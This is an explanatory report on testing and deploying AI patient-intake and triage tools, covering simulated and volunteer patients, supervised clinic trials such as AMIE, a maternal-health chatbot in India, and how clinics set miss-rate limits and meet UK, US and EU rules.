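|---|---|---|
| Asking clear, relevant questions | 4.43 to 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Covering the important information | 2.08 to 3.02 | 2.48 |
| Handling vague or uncertain answers | 2.57 to 3.32 | 3.22 |
| Summarising what the patient said | 3.19 to 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Diagnosis and reasoning | 2.63 to 3.55 | 3.55 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, but it failed to ask about past illnesses in 93% of consultations. HuatuoGPT-o1 did best on this measure and still failed in 62%. All 12 models failed to follow up uncertain answers about 90% of the time or more. If the 71-year-old said her sight "went a bit funny, not sure", most of them would probably move on to the next question.

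Coverage counts for only 10% of the overall score. On a second set of patients, drawn from psychological counselling records, GPT-5.5 again came first overall but had the lowest coverage of the 11 models tested (1.44). The coverage score is therefore worth checking separately when choosing a model for an intake summariser.

The marking has weaknesses. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it ranked GPT-5.5 first and itself second. Five medical experts reviewed 120 of the consultations, but the researchers leave formal analyses of agreement to later work. Patients in intensive care also have longer histories than most people who write to a clinic, so there is more information to miss.

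A bigger concern is that simulated patients may be too helpful. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as their most common problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer service AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who gave all the relevant information at once and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. In an intake test, a simulated patient who mentions her eye without being asked would make even a tool that never asks about eyes look thorough.

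There is also evidence that simulated patients are convincing. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang, 2026), people trying to tell GPT-4o's simulated patients from real ones recognised the simulated replies less often than they would have by guessing. But a natural-sounding reply can still reveal more than a real patient would. People who spend longer with simulated patients may also notice a difference. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) reports that evaluations consistently find that simulated patients speak fluently but respond with too little emotion.

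Testers can reduce these problems. Hua and colleagues limited each reply to 80 tokens (roughly 60 English words) to keep it as short as a text message. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of tools that explain hospital discharge instructions, gives each simulated patient a set level of education, health literacy and memory. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of these patients and rated how well each one kept to its role. Bilingual speakers would have to do this check for simulated patients who mix languages, because models tend to switch back to English.

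Simulated patients are most useful for rare conditions, because testers can run the 71-year-old's case hundreds of times and count how often the tool asks about her sight. They are less useful for unusual wording and mixed languages, because the model playing the patient may write in a way that the model under test can easily interpret. Developers should fix any failure with such a cooperative patient, but a pass is weak evidence that the tool will work with people who are harder to interview.

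### Actors and clinicians

Human actors are more realistic than simulated patients, but *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that recruiting and training them takes a lot of time and money. Actors can withhold a fact until asked, and a bilingual actor can switch languages where a bilingual patient would. A clinic could probably afford dozens of these conversations, which is enough to test its most dangerous combinations but too few to estimate a low miss rate.

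A clinician can also play the patient. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) had one neurosurgeon act out ten invented cases in Japanese for 18 models. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and then chose tests and treatments. The researchers decided in advance that a model had to score at least 80% overall and make no mistake that could directly threaten the patient's life to pass.

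Nine models tested in October 2025 averaged 48.7%, and nine newer ones tested in June 2026 averaged 69.5%. Only Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) passed. Eleven of the other models made a total of 17 life-threatening mistakes. In four of these, the model proposed giving a clot-dissolving drug at the Western dose instead of the Japanese one, and two of the four were by newer models. A test translated from English could easily miss this error, because its marking scheme might use the Western dose too.

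Models that asked more questions tended to take better histories (correlation 0.65), but Qwen3-Max used all 20 questions and scored only 61% for history-taking. Testers should therefore check which questions a tool asks as well as how many.

The neurosurgeon gave consistent answers, which made the comparison between models fairer. But he knew which model he was talking to and which symptoms mattered, and he also marked the results. A model that made no life-threatening mistakes in ten cases could still have a true rate of such mistakes as high as 26%.

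### Volunteers given a scenario

Volunteers are closer to real patients because they don't know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

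Each volunteer imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while volunteers using them did so in less than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases alone, compared with less than 44.2% for volunteers using them. These volunteers did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high.

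The conversations show where the information was lost. The table gives the share of cases in which the model named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Talking with a volunteer | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The models often failed to reach the right condition in conversation, and when they did mention it, many volunteers left it out of their final answer. The second problem matters less for an intake summariser, because a clinician makes the decision, but the first is directly relevant. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the volunteer's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The volunteer added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

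The set-up may explain part of the first loss. The volunteers had to question general chatbots, and some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The loss might be smaller with a tool built to interview patients.

Wording also affected the model's advice. Two volunteers described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

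Bean and colleagues then ran 300 conversations with simulated volunteers in place of the real ones. The simulated volunteers named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the real volunteers' rates. They also varied far less, getting the course of action right either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model. Their scores for naming conditions didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard, and their scores for choosing what to do predicted it only weakly.

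The study ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are long out of date. Newer ones may ask better questions, and newer simulated patients may be more realistic. The researchers say it is unclear whether better models will do better with real users. A developer can find out by repeating the comparison with a current product, since the study design doesn't depend on the model.

The scenarios covered common conditions, and every volunteer spoke English. Testers can adapt the method to rare conditions by describing the experience to volunteers without medical terms: "Yesterday, while you were watching television, everything went dark in your right eye for about five minutes." Some volunteers will leave this out of their first message, as a patient might, so the tool will have to ask about it. Bilingual volunteers can work from the same kind of description and write in their own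 mixture of languages.

Volunteers still aren't ill, and they have a written list of symptoms, whereas patients have to notice and remember theirs. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which also used online volunteers and invented scenarios, warns that the stakes are lower and emotions may be weaker than in real use. A frightened patient might write more than a volunteer or much less.

### Silent running

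In silent running, the tool processes real patients' messages, but clinicians don't see its outputs and work as usual. Testers later compare the stored outputs with the clinicians' decisions and the patients' records.

This works well for a tool that summarizes messages patients have already sent. A tool that interviews patients can't be completely silent, because patients see its questions and may be worried or reassured by them. Only its summary and urgency label can stay hidden.

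In Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study of AMIE, a conversational system from Google, AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers stored without showing it to patients or clinicians. Physicians later compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' own, without being told which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's conversation. The study, with only 98 patients, was also too small to show that the plans were equally safe.

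Silent running is the best way to find out what a clinic's messages are like, including how many mix languages and which spellings patients use, and how many false alarms the tool would raise in a week. But it is a slow way to learn about rare diseases. The clinic in the running example expects about two new cases of giant cell arteritis a year, so it would more likely than not see none in three months. A hundred such clinics would expect about 50 in the same period. Some of those patients may still be undiagnosed when testers check, which would make the tool's correct warnings look like false alarms.

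Testers also need to decide what to do if the hidden output is right and the clinic is wrong. Suppose the tool marks the 71-year-old "same day" and the receptionist books her for two weeks' time. If nobody looks at the outputs until the end of the trial, she could go blind even though the tool had correctly marked her as urgent. A clinician outside the booking team should check disagreements between the tool and the receptionist every day.

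Because nobody acts on the output, silent running can't show whether a nurse would read the summary, trust it too much or start to ignore it.

### Supervised use in a clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE under close supervision at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. In the study, 100 adults had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

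A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and had to stop it in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data.

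The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. They stepped in three times. One asked about possible emergency symptoms, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. A clinic running a similar trial should record these smaller corrections too, because they show what patients might have missed without a supervisor.

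Three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions established each patient's final diagnosis from records eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment (90%). It was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55.

This is a good result, but the clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, which may have influenced them. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The results also combine two versions of AMIE, because halfway through the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after replies had become too slow.

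For an intake summariser, the quality of the history matters more than the list of diagnoses. Physicians rated the history of past illnesses as inadequate in only two of AMIE's 98 conversations, while the models in AIPatient Arena often failed to ask about past illnesses at all. The very different marking methods may explain some of this gap, but AMIE also had detailed instructions for each stage of the interview, which clinicians had helped to refine, and these may have contributed. This is another reason to test the whole product rather than the model alone.

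### Who could not take part

The study excluded several groups:

- people whose record listed a primary language other than English
- people with more than one main complaint
- people with a known pregnancy, because of limits set by the research ethics board
- people with a mental-health complaint, because nobody had tested AMIE for these
- people without a laptop or desktop computer, because the screen-sharing arrangement ruled out phones
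- people whom clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care

The 71-year-old would probably have been excluded. She writes on a phone, her record may list Spanish as her main language, and her headache, jaw pain and lost vision could count as three complaints. If she had told the staff that she had lost vision, they should have sent her for emergency care.

That last exclusion is especially important for intake tools, because many of them are a patient's first point of contact, whereas patients used AMIE only after staff had removed the known emergencies. None of the participants went on to emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would have directed a real patient there in time.

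Excluding patients by the reason on their booking form can also fail. Two people had already started the conversation when it emerged that they really wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental-health concern, not the reason they had given, and the researchers removed them from the study. A clinic that limits its tool to simple complaints will also see such patients, so the tool needs a safe way to pass them to a person.

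Only about 10% of urgent care visits led to someone agreeing to join, and the participants weren't typical of the practice's patients. Just over half of them were under 50, while more than half of the practice's urgent care visits were by people over 60. The supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. All the participants knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they wrote.

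The study therefore supports further supervised use with English-speaking adults who have one non-urgent complaint and a computer. It provides no direct evidence on whether AMIE is safe for anyone else. It also can't show whether AMIE improves care, because it had no control group. In Google's own account of the study, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) say that larger controlled studies will follow and that broader populations still need research. The bilingual scribe evaluations in Riyadh and Singapore included patients who spoke other languages, but a scribe only records a consultation and doesn't choose the questions.

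A clinic that wants to include the excluded groups can add them one at a time, each with suitable supervision. For Spanish-English messages, the supervisor has to read both languages as fast as the patient types. When patients write on phones, the supervisor needs a different way to follow the conversation. Brodeur and colleagues mention one used by Alan Health, where a physician rates each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That could work for a minor complaint, but 15 minutes is a long delay for someone having a stroke. Testers should therefore try emergencies with actors first, and let the tool interview real patients only when staff can take over immediately.

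## How the decision to deploy is made

After the tests and trials, someone has to decide whether the clinic will use the tool, for which patients, and under what conditions. The decision is easier to defend if the clinic works through it in a fixed order and sets its limits before anyone sees the results.

### From intended use to signature

The clinic starts with its statement of intended use, because evidence applies only to the arrangement that was tested. Srivastava builds a framework on this point, though his only examples are invented business cases such as refunds. He asks organisations to approve a use at a stated scope: what the software may do, who checks it, how many cases it handles and for whom. If a person checks every output, the results never count towards letting the tool act alone. A clinic that tested its summariser with a nurse reading each message therefore has no evidence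 to support automatic booking.

Next comes the hazard log. Each hazard describes what could happen to a patient, and the software fault is only one of its causes. The nurse, the receptionist and an interpreter should help to write it, since they know how an ordinary day goes wrong. Part of the log for the running example might look like this:

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
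| Nurse never learns that a patient lost vision, because the summary omits it | Original message beside the summary | Nurse caught 18 of 20 planted omissions |
| Nurse believes the patient's sight is normal, because the tool wrote an unsupported denial | Tool may record a symptom as absent only if it quotes the patient saying so | No unsupported denials in 299 cases |
| Nurse reads "felt faint" for "se me fue la vista del ojo derecho" | Bilingual nurse reads the original | None yet |
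| Urgent message waits unread | Alarm after an hour, with a named deputy | Two practice runs |

The clinic then sets a limit on how many red flags can be missing from the summary without the nurse noticing, such as fewer than 1% in every group of patients. If 200 messages a year contain a red flag, a rate of 1% means two patients a year. A clinic unwilling to accept that should choose a lower limit and run a larger test. The clinic also needs a limit on over-escalation, such as 10% of routine messages. It should set both limits before the test, because a team that has already spent six months on the project may be tempted to accept 1.4% of red flags being missed when the limit was meant to be 1%.

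Testers compare the limit with the upper 95% bound on each group's rate, rather than with the observed rate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the clinic can add a safeguard, test it and recalculate the bound.

The results go into a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. For this clinic, the main claim could be that the nurse will learn of almost every red flag a patient reports in English. The safety case then sets out the test results for each group, the evidence that the nurse catches omissions, and the conditions that would make the claim false, such as a new screen that hides the original message.

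Finally, named people sign off the decision to deploy. In the English NHS, a clinical safety officer oversees the safety work. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists the officer's tasks, which include hazard workshops, reviewing the hazard log and safety case, and judging the evidence that risks have safeguards or that the organisation has accepted them. The same guidance suggests that a small practice without this expertise ask its local commissioning organisation or primary care network. A senior manager should also sign, because accepting the remaining risk commits the whole clinic.

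### Three meanings of "safe enough"

People who agree on every test result can still disagree about deployment because they compare the results with different things. Here are invented figures for a clinic's Spanish-English messages:

| Who handles the message | Red flags missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Receptionist with no interpreter (the clinic's current practice) | 30 |
| Tool, with a nurse who reads some Spanish | 12 |
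| Bilingual nurse | 3 |

The tool fails under an absolute limit of 1%. The argument for such a limit is that it protects every patient equally and doesn't loosen because the existing service is bad. Nobody would license a drug that blinds people because a nearby clinic harms patients in the same way. The limit is also easy to audit. But the bilingual nurse fails it too, so a clinic that applied it consistently would have to stop reading messages.

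A clinic could instead require the tool to be no worse than current practice. The alternative to the tool is often a tired receptionist, a doctor with ten minutes or a phone line with no interpreter, so comparing it with an ideal clinician can keep a bad service in place. The tool easily passes when compared with the clinic's current practice, but only because that practice is so poor, and it would have failed if the clinic had compared it with its bilingual nurse.

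Comparing the tool with staff also takes work that few clinics do. If both miss 10% of red flags, testers need roughly 450 red-flag messages for each to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool is no more than 5 percentage points worse. A small study that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show that the tool is within that margin.

The remaining approach is to deploy the tool if its benefits outweigh its harms. Of the three approaches, only this one counts the benefits, including shorter waits and answers for patients who would otherwise get none. Doctors reason this way about every treatment. But the people who benefit may not be the people harmed. The total may look favourable if the tool saves two minutes for each of 10,000 English speakers but misses lost vision in one Spanish speaker, who ends up blind in one eye. The clinic should therefore weigh benefits and harms within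 each group.

A sensible clinic will use more than one standard. For example, it can require the tool to do better than current practice in every patient group and also to keep the worst errors below a fixed limit. The decision is hard when the tool exceeds that limit in a group but current practice is even worse.

### Does delay harm underserved patients?

In the table above, each year of delay results in 18 missed red flags for every 100 that patients report. The caution is meant to protect these same patients. English speakers get the tool early because tests are easy to write for them, while Spanish speakers wait for evidence that nobody has made it a priority to collect.

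Opponents of early release reply that the same patients would get the least-tested version of the tool and would be the least likely to notice or report its mistakes. A tool that is better than nothing also tends to stop people from paying for anything better. If the clinic dismisses its bilingual nurse because the software supports Spanish, missed red flags rise from 3 to 12 per 100.

Both sides are right about their own comparison, so the dispute depends on what the tool would replace. A clinic can find out by reviewing how current staff handle a few hundred such messages. If the tool would replace an unaided receptionist, there is a real case for using it early under close monitoring. That use should have an end date and be renewed only if renewal is justified. If the tool would replace a competent human reader, delay harms nobody in that group. In either case, the clinic could hire an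 interpreter while it waits.

Ekstrom supports continued use of ambient scribes, with safeguards, where local evidence shows a benefit, but does not support adopting them everywhere based on early reports. Little such local evidence exists yet for multilingual patients.

### A chatbot for pregnant women in India

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a real deployment decision. A health technology company in India ran a WhatsApp service that sent weekly pregnancy advice in English, Hindi and Assamese and gained 1,500 to 3,000 new users a month. Users could type questions, but the service could reply only from a script. The company, a university team, a non-profit and a hospital built a chatbot to answer users' questions.

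The chatbot uses GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, to answer everyday questions from vetted guidelines. It doesn't diagnose. Before it answers, a triage step checks each message in two ways:

1. **Rules** look for explicit danger signs, such as heavy bleeding, a seizure or "can't breathe". So that "no bleeding" doesn't set them off, they ignore a match if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it.
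2. **Semantic matching** takes over if no rule applies. Software compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms and scores how close the meanings are. A score above 0.50 means "emergency now", and one above 0.30 means "same day".

A message's urgency also depends on whether the woman is pregnant, has recently given birth or is writing about her baby. A severe headache with changes in vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy but as a same-day problem after birth. Urgent messages get a fixed reply written by experts. The rest go to the language model, which can still escalate them.

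Each part has a predictable weakness. In "No appetite since morning, heavy bleeding", the word "no" falls within 50 characters of "bleeding", so the rule as described would ignore the bleeding and leave the case to semantic matching, which depends on the translation.

To test triage, clinical partners wrote 150 patient profiles with the right response to each, and the researchers turned them into questions.

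| | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies, including same-day cases (90) | 78 | 12 |
| Other questions (60) | 9 | 51 |

The system caught 78 of 90 emergencies, a recall of 86.7%. The exact 95% interval runs from 77.9% to 92.9%, so it could be missing anything from 1 in 14 emergencies to more than 1 in 5. It caught 43 of 45 immediate emergencies (95.6%, interval 85% to 99%) but only 35 of 45 same-day cases (77.8%, interval 63% to 89%). The researchers counted a case as caught if either the triage step or the language model escalated it, so no further automatic check would catch the 12 missed cases.

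The system also raised nine false alarms. The team preferred false alarms to missed emergencies, but knew that they frighten women, send them on needless journeys and burden clinics, so members debated many cases individually. The alarms would be less reliable in use than on the benchmark, where 89.7% were correct because 60% of the questions were emergencies. If 20 of every 1,000 real messages were emergencies and the error rates stayed the same, the system would raise about 164 alarms, of which 17 would be correct.

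The system seems to pass more easily on real messages than on the test cases. Among 781 past questions from users, only 17 triggered a fixed reply, four of them for emergencies. Three experts checked all 17 and agreed with the four emergency replies. The other 13 were refusals to answer, and two were wrong, including one to a woman who vaguely described a pain that might have been a crisis. Of the messages that triggered no fixed reply, the experts checked only a sample of 59 written answers, so the number of emergencies the system missed among the real questions is unknown.

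A language model, Gemini Pro, judged the answers to all 781 questions on 14 criteria, marking each from 1 (best) to 3. An early version of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised the chatbot for admitting uncertainty and marked Indian guidelines as errors. The researchers improved it by giving it the guideline passages and asking whether they supported each claim. Adding triage to the guideline-based chatbot improved the judge's marks for correctness from 1.57 to 1.39 and for handling emergencies from 1.22 to 1.12.

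On the 59 answers that experts also rated, the judge's correctness score was within half a point of the experts' average 81% of the time. Individual experts came that close to their colleagues' average 78% of the time. Agreement looks weaker by weighted kappa, which was 0.31 between the judge and the experts and 0.45 between experts. The researchers sensibly used the judge to compare versions of the chatbot and relied on experts to assess safety. The experts found serious factual problems in two of the 59 answers. They found no serious safety problems, but with a sample this small, the true rate of such problems could still be up to about 6%.

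The partners began a small pilot based on this evidence. The researchers call the triage results sufficient without comparing them with a limit, and any strict limit would have ruled the system out. The system caught 78 of 90 emergencies, a large improvement on the old service, which couldn't recognise an emergency in a typed question at all. But the test can't measure the risk that a woman who gets a calm answer about her headache may stay at home, when she might have asked a nurse if she had got no answer.

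The results justify a small pilot in which a clinician reads the unescalated messages every day. They don't justify leaving women alone with the chatbot, mainly because of the same-day cases. The fixed emergency replies also needed to be translated before the pilot started. They were in English only, so a Hindi speaker who reported heavy bleeding might not have been able to read the most important message. The researchers noticed this and called for translated replies. Recall was similar in the three languages (87% to 88%), but those figures come without case numbers. They can't be a simple breakdown of the 150 cases, because the accuracy in every language is higher than the overall accuracy of 86.0%.

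### Between yes and no

A clinic doesn't have to choose between full release and rejection, but every compromise has its own way of failing.

The organisation deploying the tool can exclude languages in which the tool did badly. Software then has to recognise those languages, and many language checks pick one language for the whole message. "I've had this new headache for two weeks and my scalp is sore, ayer se me fue la vista" is mostly English, so it could go straight to the tool even though its most important words ("yesterday my sight went") are in Spanish. A check trained on Hindi in Devanagari script can also fail to recognise Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The messages that the check misses are likely to be the hardest ones, so testers should run it on real mixed-language and romanised messages and count how many it misses.

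Excluding certain medical complaints fails in a similar way. If a clinic excluded eye problems, the 71-year-old would still reach the tool because she chose "headache" or "dental" on the form. Excluded patients also need a route at least as fast as the tool's, because otherwise the exclusion protects the clinic more than it protects them.

Passing uncertain cases to a person works only if the tool is uncertain when it is wrong. A tool that confidently misinterprets lost vision as faintness won't pass that case on, and the selective method in *Script Gap* had the same weakness. Clinics can reduce the problem by also passing on a random share of confident cases. Someone also has to be available to review the cases passed on. A queue left unread from Friday evening to Monday morning is more dangerous than no queue, because the patient believes somebody has read her message.

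Showing the patient's own words beside the summary is cheap, and it is the best defence against omissions if the reader knows the language and has time. Srivastava's formula for sampled checks shows what happens when time runs out:

> Share of errors caught = share the checker catches when reading × (messages read ÷ messages received)

If a nurse has time to check 100 messages a day and catches 72% of the omissions in them, her overall catch rate falls to 29% when the clinic receives 250 messages a day. The drop occurs because 150 messages go unchecked, which can't be seen in a pilot at a quiet site.

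A limited release, for example at one clinic for a few months, means a fault can affect fewer people. The clinic also learns less, especially about rare diseases, so evidence on those must still come from the earlier tests on written cases.

Stop rules state in advance which events will lead the clinic to switch the tool off, such as one red flag that both the tool and the nurse missed. These rules work only if someone discovers the event, which may not happen. Suppose a clinician rereads 50 random messages a week, 10% of messages contain a red flag, and 2% of those red flags are missed by both the tool and the nurse. The review will find one such miss every ten weeks on average. The clinic can find misses sooner by also rereading every message from patients who later went to an emergency department.

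A clinic can retest after every model update only if it knows about the update. The contract should require the vendor to give notice and to keep the old version running until the clinic has finished retesting. Running a small fixed set of cases every night can reveal unannounced changes. The clinic should keep a separate private set for the decision to deploy. Under Srivastava's prototype policy, any test of a safeguard also expires after 180 days. He chose that figure himself, but some expiry date makes sense because nurses leave and habits slip.

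### What the rules require

England has the most specific rules for this kind of software. Whether or not the product is a medical device, its manufacturer must follow the clinical safety standard DCB0129, and the organisation that uses it must follow DCB0160. Both must assess risks, keep safety documents and involve a clinical safety officer.

It is not entirely clear how far the standards are legally binding. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since changed the duty to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, and future versions are likely to use those powers. The review also says that the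 current standards don't adequately address AI. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. Many organisations don't meet the standards in practice. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports a 2026 study that found low compliance, but the study didn't cover primary care, where many intake tools would be used.

For scribes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds that users must approve outputs before anyone acts on them. It limits pilots to four months and doesn't exempt suppliers from the rules during them. It says buyers should confirm that the product works for patients with different accents and define their own measures of accuracy. It suggests a target of 99.9% for system availability but gives no target for the accuracy of the notes. England's health safety investigators have also opened an investigation into these tools, according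 to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Where a risk remains too high and can't practicably be reduced, they may weigh it against the benefit. A vendor that follows ISO 14971 still has to meet DCB0129, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice site.

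Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. According to the UK device regulator's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, July 2026), a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device. The same scribe becomes one if the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", or if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. A disclaimer doesn't undo such claims. Devices in class IIa and above need outside certification. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 AI scribes on offer to UK clinicians in November 2025. The makers of nine claimed that their products were devices, all in the lowest class.

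The United States excludes decision-support software from medical device law if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse images or body signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, and support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the software's reasons independently rather than rely mainly on it. Urgency matters for this last condition because people in a hurry rely more on automated suggestions. The FDA won't enforce device rules for software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that does this for acute back pain after an injury remains a device. This leniency is policy rather than law, as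 Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out, so the agency could withdraw it.

Neither regulator's examples include a tool that summarises a patient's message before a visit, so the table is only an interpretation of their guidance.

| What the intake tool does | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Condenses the message for a clinician to review | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
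| Also suggests how urgent the case is | Probably a device | Probably a device if the decision could be urgent |
| Also suggests diagnoses to the clinician | Device | Depends on the four conditions |
| Tells the patient what may be wrong | Device | The exclusion for professionals doesn't apply |

A vendor could take its software outside medical device law by removing the urgency label. That wouldn't make the summary safer, because leaving out the 71-year-old's lost vision could still lead to her going blind.

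US clinics that receive federal money must also follow section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination. The health department's 2024 rules require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, as it surely is for a message about sudden blindness. Clinics must also make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as age, sex or national origin, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. An urgency tool that uses a patient's age is one of these. Clinics should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 wording.

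The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the date for AI built into medical devices as 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, they will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

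None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate. They require a clinic or manufacturer to assess the risk, write down its reasoning and put someone in charge. Whoever signs off on the deployment decides what miss rate is acceptable.

### The decision for the 71-year-old's clinic

The clinic tested the tool against its limit of 1%. It assumed the nurse would catch 72% of omissions, the lower bound from her test on English messages.

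| Group | Red flags missed | Upper 95% bound | After the nurse's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, common conditions | 1 of 628 | 0.8% | 0.2% | Pass |
| English, misspelled or everyday wording | 0 of 299 | 1.0% | 0.3% | Pass |
| English, rare and dangerous conditions | 3 of 299 | 2.6% | 0.7% | Pass only with the nurse |
| Mixed Spanish and English | 12 of 299 | 6.4% | 1.8%, if a bilingual nurse does as well | Fail |
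| Spoken messages | Not tested | None | None | Fail |

The third row depends on the nurse spotting a missing jaw symptom as reliably as she spotted the planted omissions, so the clinic should include some missing jaw symptoms in her test. If the 71-year-old writes in English, the tool summarizes her message and a nurse reads the summary alongside the original. If she writes in both Spanish and English, her message skips the tool and goes to someone who can read it.

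| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults type a message in English. The tool summarises it and suggests an urgency. Within an hour, a nurse reads both versions and decides when the patient comes in. |
| Worst hazard | A red flag goes unnoticed and the patient loses her sight. |
| Limits, set before testing | Under 1% of red flags unnoticed in every group; at most 10% of routine messages over-escalated. |
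| Release | One clinic, four months, up to 100 messages a day for each nurse. |
| Spanish and mixed messages | No summary. A bilingual nurse reads the original within an hour. If none is on duty, staff phone the patient with an interpreter within the same hour. |
| Language check | Any Spanish phrase sends the message to the bilingual nurse, even if the rest is in English. Staff reread a daily sample of messages that the check passed as English. |
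| Stop rule | Switch the tool off after one red flag that both the tool and the nurse missed, or if urgent messages wait more than an hour on two days in a week. |
| Retesting | After every change to the model, instructions or screen, and at least every six months. |
| Legal check | Vendor shows how it classified the urgency label under device law. |
| Remaining risk | Up to 0.7% of red flags in rare conditions may go unnoticed. Spanish speakers get no benefit from the tool yet. |
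| Signatures | Vendor's safety officer for the product; clinic's safety officer for the safety case; medical director for the remaining risk. |
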